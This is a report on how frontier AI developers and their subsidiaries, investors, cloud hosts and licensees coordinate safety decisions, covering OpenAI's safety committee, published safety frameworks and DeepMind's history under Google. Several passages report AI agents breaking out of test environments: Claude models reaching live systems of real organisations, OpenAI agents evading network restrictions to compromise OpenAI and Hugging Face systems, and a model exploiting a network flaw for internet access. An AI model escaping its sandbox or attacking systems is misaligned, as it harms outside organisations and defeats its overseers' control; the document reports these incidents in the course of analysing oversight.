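# Coordinating safety decisions across the subsidiaries and partners of a frontier AI developer

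## Which companies and which decisions have to be coordinated?

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the limit of current capability. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. Microsoft, long known mainly as OpenAI's partner, now builds its own models too. Most of these names cover several legally separate companies. Developers also work with partners, which are outside firms that rent computers to them, resell their models or test the models for dangerous abilities.

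A safety decision is a decision to train, use internally, release, restrict, secure or withdraw a model because of the harm it could cause. When a developer makes one, other companies often have to act on it. For example, if a developer decides to withdraw a model because it gives usable help with cyberattacks, it can shut down its own service the same day. But a partner that runs its own copy has to shut that copy down itself, and a foreign subsidiary may have promised its customers continued access. Coordination means getting these companies to the same result, or at least to results that do not undermine one another.

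The difficulty arises because a trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that fits on ordinary storage and can be copied exactly. Anyone with a copy and enough suitable computers can run the model, regardless of who paid for the training.

### Orders and promises

A developer has two ways to make another organisation do something. If it holds a majority of the votes in a company, it can choose the directors, who appoint the managers, so in effect it can give orders. If it has only a contract, it can insist that the other side keep its promises and, if they are broken, withhold payment, end the agreement or go to court. The developer can give an order to deal with a danger that nobody foresaw when the relationship began, but it can enforce a contract only as written, and even an urgent court application can take days.

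An office or division is legally part of its company. For example, Microsoft AI, which develops Microsoft's own models, is a division that Microsoft's management can instruct like any other department. However, what employees call "the Dublin office" may be a separately registered company.

A subsidiary is a legally separate company that a parent controls, usually through a majority of votes. It has its own directors, signs its own contracts and owes its own debts. The parent can direct it through those directors, whom the parent appoints and can replace. OpenAI's founding nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to expand research and deployment, according to the company's *Our structure*. A subsidiary need not build models. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic has a wholly owned subsidiary with a public benefit purpose that holds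 846,840,960 Anthropic shares, just under 5% of the fully diluted total.

Sister companies have the same parent. Neither can instruct the other, so a developer that wants its sister to stop using a model must either persuade it or ask their parent, which can instruct both. Two companies are not sisters just because they share a chief executive. Elon Musk runs both Tesla and SpaceX, and Tesla invested $2 billion in xAI shortly before xAI became a SpaceX subsidiary (Fortune, 2026). That investment made Tesla a shareholder but did not put it in SpaceX's chain of command.

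In a joint venture, two or more companies own and govern a business together under an agreement. Each owner typically appoints some of the directors, and the agreement lists the actions that need every owner's consent. If two owners hold equal shares, each needs the other's agreement to make a decision. A majority owner can decide everything except the listed matters, so a developer's control over a joint venture depends on the agreement as well as the size of its shareholding.

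The developer can only hold its remaining kinds of partner to agreed terms. A cloud host, for example, owns the computers on which the developer trains or runs its models, as Amazon and Google do for Anthropic. The developer cannot tell the host's employees how to guard a building. These agreements can involve enormous sums. Mint put Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion.

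A licensee has a contractual right to use the developer's technology, but what licensees receive varies widely. Fortune (2025) reported that, under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models until 2030 or until OpenAI reached verified artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work), whichever came first. Other licensees get only a connection to a model that stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can cut that connection within minutes. Once a licensee holds the weights, the developer has to ask the licensee to delete them and then find a way to check that it did.

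A testing contractor gets access to a model to look for dangerous abilities. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), independent evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything. Their work can also cause harm. *Who Can Say No?* recounts that Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had reached the internet from a test environment run by a third party and entered the live systems of real organisations.

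Signing a contract does not guarantee compliance. Anthropic estimated that between 5% and 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were violating its terms of service, according to Mint's report on the prospectus. The estimate covers customers, not cloud hosts or licensees with copies of the weights, and it combines serious and trivial breaches, so it doesn't measure how often major partners break their contracts. It does show that customers break the terms on a large scale even when the developer still controls their access to the model.

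### What control means

A company's affiliates are the companies connected to it by a chain of control: its parent, its subsidiaries and its parent's other subsidiaries. Its controlled affiliates are only those it can direct itself. OpenAI's nonprofit, for example, is an affiliate of the for-profit company it controls, but not a controlled affiliate. A venture in which the for-profit held 30% of the votes, without the right to appoint most of the directors, would usually not be a controlled affiliate either. Statutes define these terms in different ways.

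The wording of a commitment affects which companies it covers. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained several commitments when she reviewed OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. One of them, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), gives the nonprofit's safety committee oversight of "OpenAI and its controlled affiliates". That phrase doesn't cover a cloud host or licensee, however much of OpenAI's technology it runs.

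At OpenAI and Anthropic, the two developers with the best public documentation, control does not follow the size of a shareholding. The OpenAI nonprofit held about 26% of the for-profit company after the restructuring, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*, yet it alone appoints that company's directors. Amazon and Google together hold 28.4% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no votes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its share sale, a company owned by Anthropic's seven founders gets a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits.

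The prospectus also describes Anthropic as a "controlled company". This label comes from the Nasdaq stock exchange and concerns who controls Anthropic, so it doesn't identify Anthropic's own controlled affiliates. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* attributes this status to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose financially disinterested trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's board.

Shareholdings don't show who has control in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can monitor or stop a system, from institutional control, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop. In a network of companies, different companies can easily end up holding each kind. For example, a cloud host may be able to cut the power to a model but have no right to do so, while the developer has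 the right but lacks the technical means.

### The decisions, in the order they arise

A model passes through seven kinds of safety decision between the first weeks of training and its retirement.

1. Whether to continue a training run. Training a large model can take months, and the developer can test partial versions along the way. If a test turns up something alarming, somebody has to decide whether the run goes on, possibly on computers that belong to a cloud host.
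2. Whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, that triggers review or stronger safeguards. This is a judgment from test results, some of which may come from a contractor, and two companies can read the same results differently.
3. Whether to use the model internally. Employees may work with a model long before customers do, and a subsidiary or sister company may ask for early access too.
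4. Whether to release it, to whom and through which companies. A developer may open its own service to a few hundred customers while a reseller is waiting to offer the model to thousands.
5. Which safeguards to apply. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline dangerous requests, travels with the weights. Misuse filters and monitoring run alongside the model, so every company that runs a copy has to install and maintain them.
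6. How to protect copies of the weights: how many may exist, in which buildings, and which employees can reach them.
7. How to respond to an incident. Someone must notice it, tell the other companies that run the model, and decide whether to restrict or withdraw it.

The order is only approximate. A sensible developer decides on safeguards and security before release and revises both afterwards, and an incident can make everyone reconsider whether training should continue.

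Coordination has to cover decisions made before release, although public attention tends to focus on release because that is when outsiders first meet the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues call release the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and count among the earlier ones which evaluations a company ran and which incidents it classed as minor. They advocate keeping records of such decisions, and "hundreds" is not an actual count, but the events they describe support the general point. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training runs and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July. None of this depended on a public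 release, so coordinating release decisions alone would not have helped Hugging Face.

### Why one careless company matters

When several companies run the same model weights, a lapse at one can make the others' precautions ineffective, whereas if each company trained its own model, a lapse would mostly affect the company responsible. A customer whom one host bans for trying to design malware can open an account with another. Someone who wants to steal the weights will look for the company with the weakest security.

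One company with weak security can account for most of the risk that a model's weights are stolen. Suppose five companies hold copies. Four each have a 1% chance per year of losing the weights to a thief, and a careless fifth has a 10% chance. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen in a year is 1 − (0.99⁴ × 0.90), or about 13.5%. If the four careful companies halved their own risk, the total would drop only to 11.8%. If the careless one cut its risk to 1%, the total would drop to 4.9%. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones, but the same pattern holds whenever one company's risk is much higher than the others'. The developer may therefore reduce the total risk most by spending its next dollar of security at another company.

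Other kinds of failure are less likely to be independent across hosts. A prompt that defeats refusal training at one host will probably defeat it at all of them, because they run the same model. The host that first sees the prompt has to warn the others before it spreads, so speed of communication matters more than the number of copies. Theft also differs in being nearly irreversible, since a developer can reopen a service it closed by mistake but has no reliable way to recall a stolen file.

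Companies can coordinate their safety decisions and still use different settings. A testing contractor, for example, may need a version with the misuse filters switched off to learn what the model can do without them. The danger comes from differences that nobody chose, such as a filter update that a reseller never installed.

### Six groups in December 2026

The six developers have different corporate structures, and several of these changed during 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November, and Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the technology companies that bought further shares privately, according to IT-Online's *Anthropic valued at $2trn in record IPO* (2026). OpenAI postponed its listing and raised private money instead. In February, Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI, and Nvidia and SoftBank committed $30 billion each, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI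 secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring had left Microsoft with about 27% of the for-profit company, but ownership percentages have probably shifted since these investments. The nonprofit has kept its control, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), which dates from 4 December.

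The evidence for xAI is thinner. SpaceX acquired it in early 2026, reportedly through a reverse triangular merger. In such a merger, the buyer creates a temporary company and merges it into the target, which survives as a subsidiary and generally keeps its contracts in its own name. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI acquisition means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) gives this account but warns that all information about the structure of the private deal is indirect or speculative. The post also predates SpaceX's stock market listing in June.

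| Developer | Main entities | Main outside owners and partners | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation (nonprofit); OpenAI Group PBC (for-profit subsidiary) and its controlled affiliates | Microsoft (shareholder, licensee, cloud host); Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank (investors) | Structure and Microsoft terms: October 2025. Foundation's control: December 2026 |
| Google | Alphabet (listed parent); Google (subsidiary); Google DeepMind (AI unit within Google) | Anthropic (Google owns 13.7% without votes and is its cloud host) | Stake: November 2026. Group structure: before 2026 |
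| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC (listed); a wholly owned public benefit subsidiary | Long-Term Benefit Trust and founders' company (special voting shares); Amazon and Google (non-voting shareholders, cloud hosts); Microsoft (investor, supplier); SpaceX (supplier) | October and November 2026 |
| xAI | SpaceX (listed parent); xAI (subsidiary); X, the social network, which xAI bought in 2025 | Tesla and the Saudi company Humain (investors) | February and March 2026; SpaceX listing: June 2026 |
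| Meta | Meta Platforms (listed); AI work inside the company | Firms that run the Llama models Meta offered for download (licensees) | Before 2026 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Corporation (listed); Microsoft AI (division) | OpenAI (stake, licence, cloud contract); Anthropic (stake, supply contract) | OpenAI terms: October 2025. Anthropic: November 2026 |

PBC stands for public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for its shareholders.

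Some competing developers are also linked as investors or suppliers. Google trains models that compete with Claude, rents Anthropic the computers that Claude runs on, and owns more than an eighth of Anthropic. Microsoft has stakes in two rival developers and builds models that compete with theirs. SpaceX owns xAI and has a large supply contract with Anthropic. A developer's safety decision can therefore involve a direct competitor that hosts its models or supplies it, and a security failure at one large cloud company could expose the weights of more than one frontier model.

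## Who has the final say inside a corporate group?

A parent company can instruct its subsidiaries, but someone inside the parent has to decide on the instructions. In most companies, the board of directors has the final say and leaves everyday decisions to the chief executive. Some frontier developers have added an advisory panel, a special committee of directors or an outside trust. Some of these bodies can only give advice. Others can prevent an action by withholding consent (an approval right) or halt training, testing or deployment already under way (stop authority).

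OpenAI's arrangement has the best public documentation. Two state attorneys general examined it in 2025, and two of its directors answered questions about it under oath in 2026.

### From test results to a release at OpenAI

The written procedure is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a company policy on models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It covers three dangerous abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each ability has a High threshold, at which a model significantly increases an existing danger, and a Critical threshold, at which it creates a new kind of danger. A release decision has five steps.

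1. Staff test the model and write a Capabilities Report. They must do this for every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, and for some AI agents that only employees will use.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for deeper testing.
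3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited release.
4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and may reject the group's advice.
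5. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of directors, can review the decision and demand information. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

The advisory group can influence decisions but cannot veto them. Management appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without it. Under the policy, the group cannot "filibuster". This prevents a slow panel from delaying an urgent restriction, but it also means that the group cannot restrain a chief executive who has already decided. Only the directors can do that, and the policy has them review decisions after management has made them.

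The policy dates from April 2025, six months before OpenAI's restructuring. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. OpenAI had also published a narrower document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with Californian and European rules. The older policy was still in effect in September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of campaigners and lawyers who monitor the restructuring.

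OpenAI has since added reviews at earlier stages. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before outside release. The post adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the SSC. The word "may" leaves it unclear which determinations must go to either body.

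The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of any model that reaches the Critical threshold until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI also expected to update the policy before any model got that far. This written procedure was tested in the summer of 2026. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that a model called Astra might have crossed the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it had. The company had still not updated the policy, and Not For Private Gain accuses it of improvising safeguards that it should have specified in advance.

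OpenAI could answer that it did specify the safeguards a Critical model requires, since *Path to Astra* has a section on them. It had also paused some training and testing when Astra approached the threshold. But under the policy, management decided whether those safeguards were good enough, though the directors could intervene.

### What the 2025 memorandum added

The committee's stronger powers come from a memorandum of understanding that OpenAI's nonprofit signed with the California Attorney General (2025) in October 2025. The Attorney General agreed not to object to the restructuring if OpenAI kept certain commitments. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit company is OpenAI Group.

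Paragraph 9 of the memorandum places the SSC in the Foundation and gives it oversight of the safety and security practices of "the Corporation and its controlled affiliates" when they develop and deploy models. This wording comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024, so "the Corporation" is presumably the nonprofit, and OpenAI Group is one of the affiliates it controls. The paragraph also gives the SSC an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions relating to safety and security, which the Foundation and OpenAI Group must put into a contract.

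An approval right is stronger than the power of review in the Preparedness Framework. Suppose management approves a release for Wednesday, and the committee's members finish reading the Safeguards Report on Friday. If they can only review the decision, the public will have had the model for two days before the committee objects. If the release needs the committee's approval, it can't go ahead while the members are still undecided.

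Paragraph 10 bars the chair, Zico Kolter, who sits on the Foundation's board, from being a director of OpenAI Group. He can attend all of OpenAI Group's board and committee meetings as an observer, and he receives everything its directors regularly receive, plus any extra information they get about safety. This lets him hear the company's commercial plans without being responsible for its commercial results. The restriction applies only to the chair, so the committee's other members may sit on both boards.

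Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model is below the thresholds at which the company's own rules would stop it, so management can't defeat an objection by showing that the model passed its tests. Paragraph 8 requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding on safety and security.

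These powers are clearest for releases. Paragraph 11 does not mention halting a training run, ending employees' use of a model or withdrawing a model that is already public. Paragraph 9 covers development as well as deployment, so a broadly worded approval right could extend to all three. Whether it does depends on the contract, which OpenAI had to give to the California Attorney General but has not published. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has also not explained what it counts as a "safety and security" matter.

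If OpenAI Group defied the committee, the Foundation could replace the company's directors. The state also has some leverage, because the Foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, and disputes over the memorandum go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

### How far the committee's authority reaches

Suppose the committee decides that a released model gives too much help with cyberattacks and must run with a new misuse filter. OpenAI Group can install the filter on its own service. But three hypothetical organisations also offer the model: a wholly owned subsidiary in Singapore, a joint venture in which OpenAI Group has 30% of the votes, and a licensee that runs its own copy of the weights.

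The Singapore subsidiary is the easiest case. It is a controlled affiliate, so the committee's oversight covers it. Whether the approval right also applies is less certain, because paragraph 9 ties that right to OpenAI Group's actions. If the subsidiary's own directors carried on without the filter, they could argue that OpenAI Group had done nothing that needed approval. But the committee could require OpenAI Group to instruct the subsidiary, replace its directors or stop supplying it with the model. Local law might slow this down, since the subsidiary's directors have their own legal duties.

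The joint venture would usually not be a controlled affiliate, but the memorandum doesn't define "controlled affiliates", so an unusual definition in the contract could change this. If it isn't one, the committee has no direct authority over the venture, though it does have authority over OpenAI Group's decision to supply the model. It could refuse consent unless the supply agreement let OpenAI Group impose new filters or suspend the service. Without such a clause, OpenAI Group has to persuade the other owners, so the committee has the most influence before OpenAI Group signs.

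The licensee is outside the corporate group. The committee can stop OpenAI Group from sending the licensee a newer model, but it can't order the licensee to install a filter or delete its copy. At most, it can require OpenAI Group to enforce whatever terms the licence contains.

The Preparedness Framework offers one chance to deal with this problem early. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that can require a new assessment, and it includes limits on who may receive the weights as a possible safeguard. If OpenAI treats delivering weights to a licensee the same way, the directors can ask what the licence allows while they can still refuse. The framework does not mention subsidiaries or affiliates, so any duty they have to follow it must come from somewhere else, such as an instruction from OpenAI Group.

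### How the committee has used its powers

The main evidence about the committee's work comes from Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*. Elon Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning the nonprofit's original purpose to make money, and his lawyer argued that the Foundation was only nominally in charge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. Kolter testified that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. The committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also testified that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

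The advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The verdict is not a judgment on how well the committee works.

Kolter was well placed to know what the committee had done, but he had a reason to present it as effective. His testimony suggests that the committee is not purely ceremonial. However, the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why. Some of the delays may predate the October 2025 memorandum, because the committee already had authority under the board's 2024 resolution. The two delays are also hard to interpret without knowing how many releases the committee reviewed. Kolter described requests that met no resistance, so his testimony does not show what would happen if management refused.

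A committee of part-time directors is poorly suited to emergencies, when somebody may have to stop a model within minutes. OpenAI has built a system for this called the "Control Room", which can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's November post. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so individual research teams do not have to build their own off switches.

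The same report describes a longer stoppage in September 2026. OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training used a network flaw to gain limited internet access. These events show that OpenAI can stop its models quickly and is sometimes willing to do so at considerable cost. It is less clear who may order a stop and whether work can resume without the committee's consent.

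### Doubts about the committee's independence

Not For Private Gain published its assessment in September 2026. Its authors work at Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and at Encode AI. They considered the restructuring a major loss for the public, so they are not neutral, but they cite specific commitments and credit OpenAI where they think it has complied. For example, they rate the company compliant on the committee's power to halt releases, based on Kolter's testimony.

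One of their criticisms is that the boards overlap. At the time, every Foundation director except Kolter was also a director of OpenAI Group, so every other member of the SSC sat on both boards. A member who votes to stop a release may therefore have to explain the lost revenue at the next OpenAI Group board meeting. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

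Paragraph 8 of the memorandum partly addresses this by forbidding the directors of OpenAI Group to put profit ahead of the mission in safety matters. In law, the two boards should apply the same test. However, the rule can't prevent a director who spends most meetings discussing growth from becoming more optimistic about a model's safety. An outsider would also find it difficult to prove that money had influenced a judgment about risk.

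The coalition also found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI Group. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit had no staff dedicated to AI safety research and called it a "grantmaking organization". He was asked about researchers, so his answer doesn't settle whether anyone helps the committee with oversight. The memorandum also entitles the Foundation to free help from OpenAI Group's employees, who would give the committee expertise but would be checking the work of their own colleagues and managers.

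These doubts are harder to settle because the contract is undisclosed. The coalition could only presume that the committee's approval right exists as promised. It also did not know whether anyone had told the committee about warning signs before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. OpenAI has announced that the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

Two of the commitments had deadlines around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had to appoint a second director who would sit only on the Foundation's board, and OpenAI Group had to publish its first annual report on progress towards its mission. The coalition's September assessment marked both as "to be determined" and came too early to show whether OpenAI met them. The second director would reduce the overlap between the two boards, but neither the memorandum nor the Delaware Department of Justice's summary requires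 that person to join the SSC.

California sued OpenAI in November, and Attorney General Rob Bonta accused the company of having a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The remarks ITPro quotes are allegations and do not mention the SSC. OpenAI then announced agreements giving four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, deep access to its internal models and systems. If their findings go directly to the committee, its members will depend less on what management tells them.

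### Anthropic, Meta and xAI

Less is public about who has authority at the other developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), is the most useful comparison. It examines the policies that twelve companies had published on catastrophic risks from AI. Some of those policies have changed since, so the table gives dates.

| Developer | Who decides | Who can stop a release | Does the policy bind affiliates? | Date of evidence |
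|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designee | SSC; Foundation's board | The policy does not mention them, but the SSC oversees controlled affiliates | Policy: April 2025. SSC: October 2025 |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people; board of directors | Not addressed in the study | May 2025 policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026 |
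| Meta | Apparently a leadership team | The same team; board of directors | Not addressed in the study | 2025 |
| xAI | Vague in the policy | xAI's management; SpaceX, through the directors it appoints | Not addressed in the study | Policy: August 2025. SpaceX's control: early 2026 |

The entries for boards of directors and for SpaceX reflect the ordinary powers of a board and a parent company, not a special safety role given to them by the policy.

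Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, reports on a model's abilities and safeguards went to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer's duties included approving relevant training and deployment decisions. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether the officer mainly made decisions or advised and challenged those who did. This matters because an officer who helps make a decision is badly placed to check it independently. Employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously to the officer, or to the board if the report was about the officer.

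The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect a majority of Anthropic's directors, received the decision and the supporting reports before deployment. The study describes no right for the trust to refuse consent. To stop an imminent release, the trustees would have to persuade management or the directors, or start replacing directors. OpenAI's committee can stop a particular release more directly, while Anthropic's trust has more influence over who runs the company in the long term.

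Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3 in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues did not score the new version, but they report that it removed the commitments to pause unilaterally. The roles in the table may also have changed.

Meta builds its models mostly inside one company, so management can instruct the staff directly. Its policy mentions a leadership team and commits Meta to stop development if safeguards fail, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes described in the policy. If a competitor's model already provided the same help, Meta could argue that its own was not unique and continue development. Neither management nor the board can recall weights that Meta has already published.

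xAI's policy has more detail on emergency responses than on who makes ordinary release decisions. The company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", but is not required to. The study gave xAI zero for structured reporting of risks to senior management and the board.

This policy also predates SpaceX's acquisition of xAI. As the parent company, SpaceX now has the final say over xAI's models, even if the policy never mentions SpaceX. A policy that a subsidiary adopts for itself does not normally bind its parent. If SpaceX ran an xAI model for its own purposes, xAI's safety policy would restrict SpaceX only if SpaceX had also adopted the policy or agreed to follow it.

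### How the published policies score

Stelling and colleagues scored each of the twelve policies on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. A policy gets 0% on a criterion if it doesn't mention the subject and 100% if its coverage is exemplary. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher gave the initial governance scores, and two others reviewed all the scores for consistency.

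The median governance score was 20%. A company that matched the best of the twelve policies on each criterion would have scored 75%. According to the study, companies could borrow much of this from older industries, which have long had risk committees, internal auditors and dedicated risk officers. The table shows six developers' overall governance scores and their scores on three of the underlying criteria.

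| Developer | Governance overall | Rules for release decisions | Risk committee of the board | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 75% | 90% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 75% | 10% or less | 50% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% or less | 10% |
| Meta | 15% | 75% | 10% or less | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 50% or more | 10% or less | 10% |

Most of these companies explain how they decide on a release much better than they explain who could overrule the decision. Meta, for example, scores 75% for its release rules but no more than 10% for board oversight. Google DeepMind's policy refers only to "appropriate corporate governance bodies". OpenAI's overall score is low partly because it lacks internal audit, which would give the board information from outside the management chain.

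The scores measure what a company has written, and its conduct may be better or worse. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the customary document describing the model and its test results, although it had committed to share such results. OpenAI's 90% for a board committee is based on the text of the April 2025 policy and doesn't reflect whether the committee has enough staff. Results also vary with the method. Meta scored 21% overall in this study and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas another assessment, by AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI had also helped write the policy of G42, an Emirati firm that came second on governance with 38%.

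None of the governance criteria that the authors discuss concerns subsidiaries or affiliates, so a developer could score well for decisions made at its headquarters even if its policy did not apply to a subsidiary running the same model abroad.

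## Can a subsidiary keep its own authority over safety?

A subsidiary that wants final authority over safety needs its parent company to give up some control. DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in January 2014, spent about seven years trying to arrange this. Its founders got a promise of an ethics board and, reportedly, a contract, but never the separate legal structure they wanted. The head of DeepMind now reports to Google's chief executive. Much of this history comes from anonymous sources, and neither company has published the contract.

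### The 2014 agreement and its ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*, published three years after Google bought the company, reported that Google had agreed as part of the sale to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of the technology. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, told the newspaper that DeepMind accepted Google's offer partly because of the promised board, and that the offer was not the best in purely financial terms. He said he did not know the details of the negotiations.

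In 2019, Hodson gave a fuller account in *DeepMind and Google*, reporting that the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The contract reportedly prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and put DeepMind's core AGI technology, if it ever created any, under the control of a panel called the Ethics Board.

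Hodson interviewed 25 people for the article, but his description of the contract comes from one anonymous person familiar with the deal. Another source told him that all three founders sat on the board. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement. Later articles, such as 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates*, repeat Hodson's account without adding a new source. Google almost certainly promised a board, since senior DeepMind staff publicly confirmed that it existed, but the board's legal powers are much less certain.

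Even if Hodson's source was right, the agreement was narrow. A board that controls only AGI has no say over less capable models, which can still help someone carry out a cyberattack. Hodson also does not report who would decide when DeepMind's technology had become AGI. Google could use that decision to put off the board's authority indefinitely, or the board could use it to claim control of a valuable commercial product.

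The public knows very little about what the board did. The Guardian repeatedly asked who sat on it, what they discussed and whether they had officially met, and received one answer on the record. In January 2016, Hassabis said the board had convened, its discussions were confidential and its purpose for now was to educate its members. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reports that Suleyman later said the board dealt with AGI, which he treated as a problem 10 to 30 years away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the slow start, telling The Guardian that it was more important to do this work well than quickly. None of these accounts gives an example of the board approving, delaying or refusing anything.

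### How Google took over DeepMind Health

The takeover of DeepMind's health division is better documented. Suleyman set up the division in 2016 to build Streams, a program to warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because Streams needed hospital records, he also created an Independent Review Panel of outside experts. They were unpaid, could speak publicly and were to issue a statement every year.

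One of them, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that he left because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight. Bracken had asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed at the idea. A DeepMind spokesperson had "no recollection" of this. The panel's head, Julian Huppert, argued that its members could be more radical than ordinary directors because they had no duty of confidentiality.

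In November 2018, Google created its own health division, and within days DeepMind Health was set to join it. DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman had written in 2016 that "at no stage" would patient data be linked with Google accounts, products or services, and critics saw the merger as a broken promise. DeepMind replied that turning its Streams app into a Google service did not allow Google to use the data for other products, and that the hospitals' contracts would move to Google only if the hospitals consented.

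If so, a hospital could refuse something that DeepMind's own reviewers could only criticise. The hospitals had contracts and were outside the corporate group, so Google couldn't change their rights by reorganising a subsidiary.

Hodson found that Google had otherwise interfered little with DeepMind. He attributed this partly to Hassabis's informal power. Many researchers felt more loyal to him than to Google and might have joined a competitor if he had left. DeepMind's scientific successes also gave Google good publicity. But this protection depended on Hassabis's position and on DeepMind's continued scientific success.

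### The failed negotiations and the merger

DeepMind's founders also wanted a legal structure that would outlast their personal influence. According to *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, they wanted DeepMind to become a semi-independent company under Alphabet, Google's parent, with its own oversight board. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, sounded agreeable when he met Hassabis in January 2017. The next day, the Alphabet executive David Drummond told Hassabis that Pichai opposed the plan. Pichai reportedly considered AI too important to Google's business to let DeepMind go. Mallaby's book is the source of the story about an abandoned oversight board that circulated in 2026.

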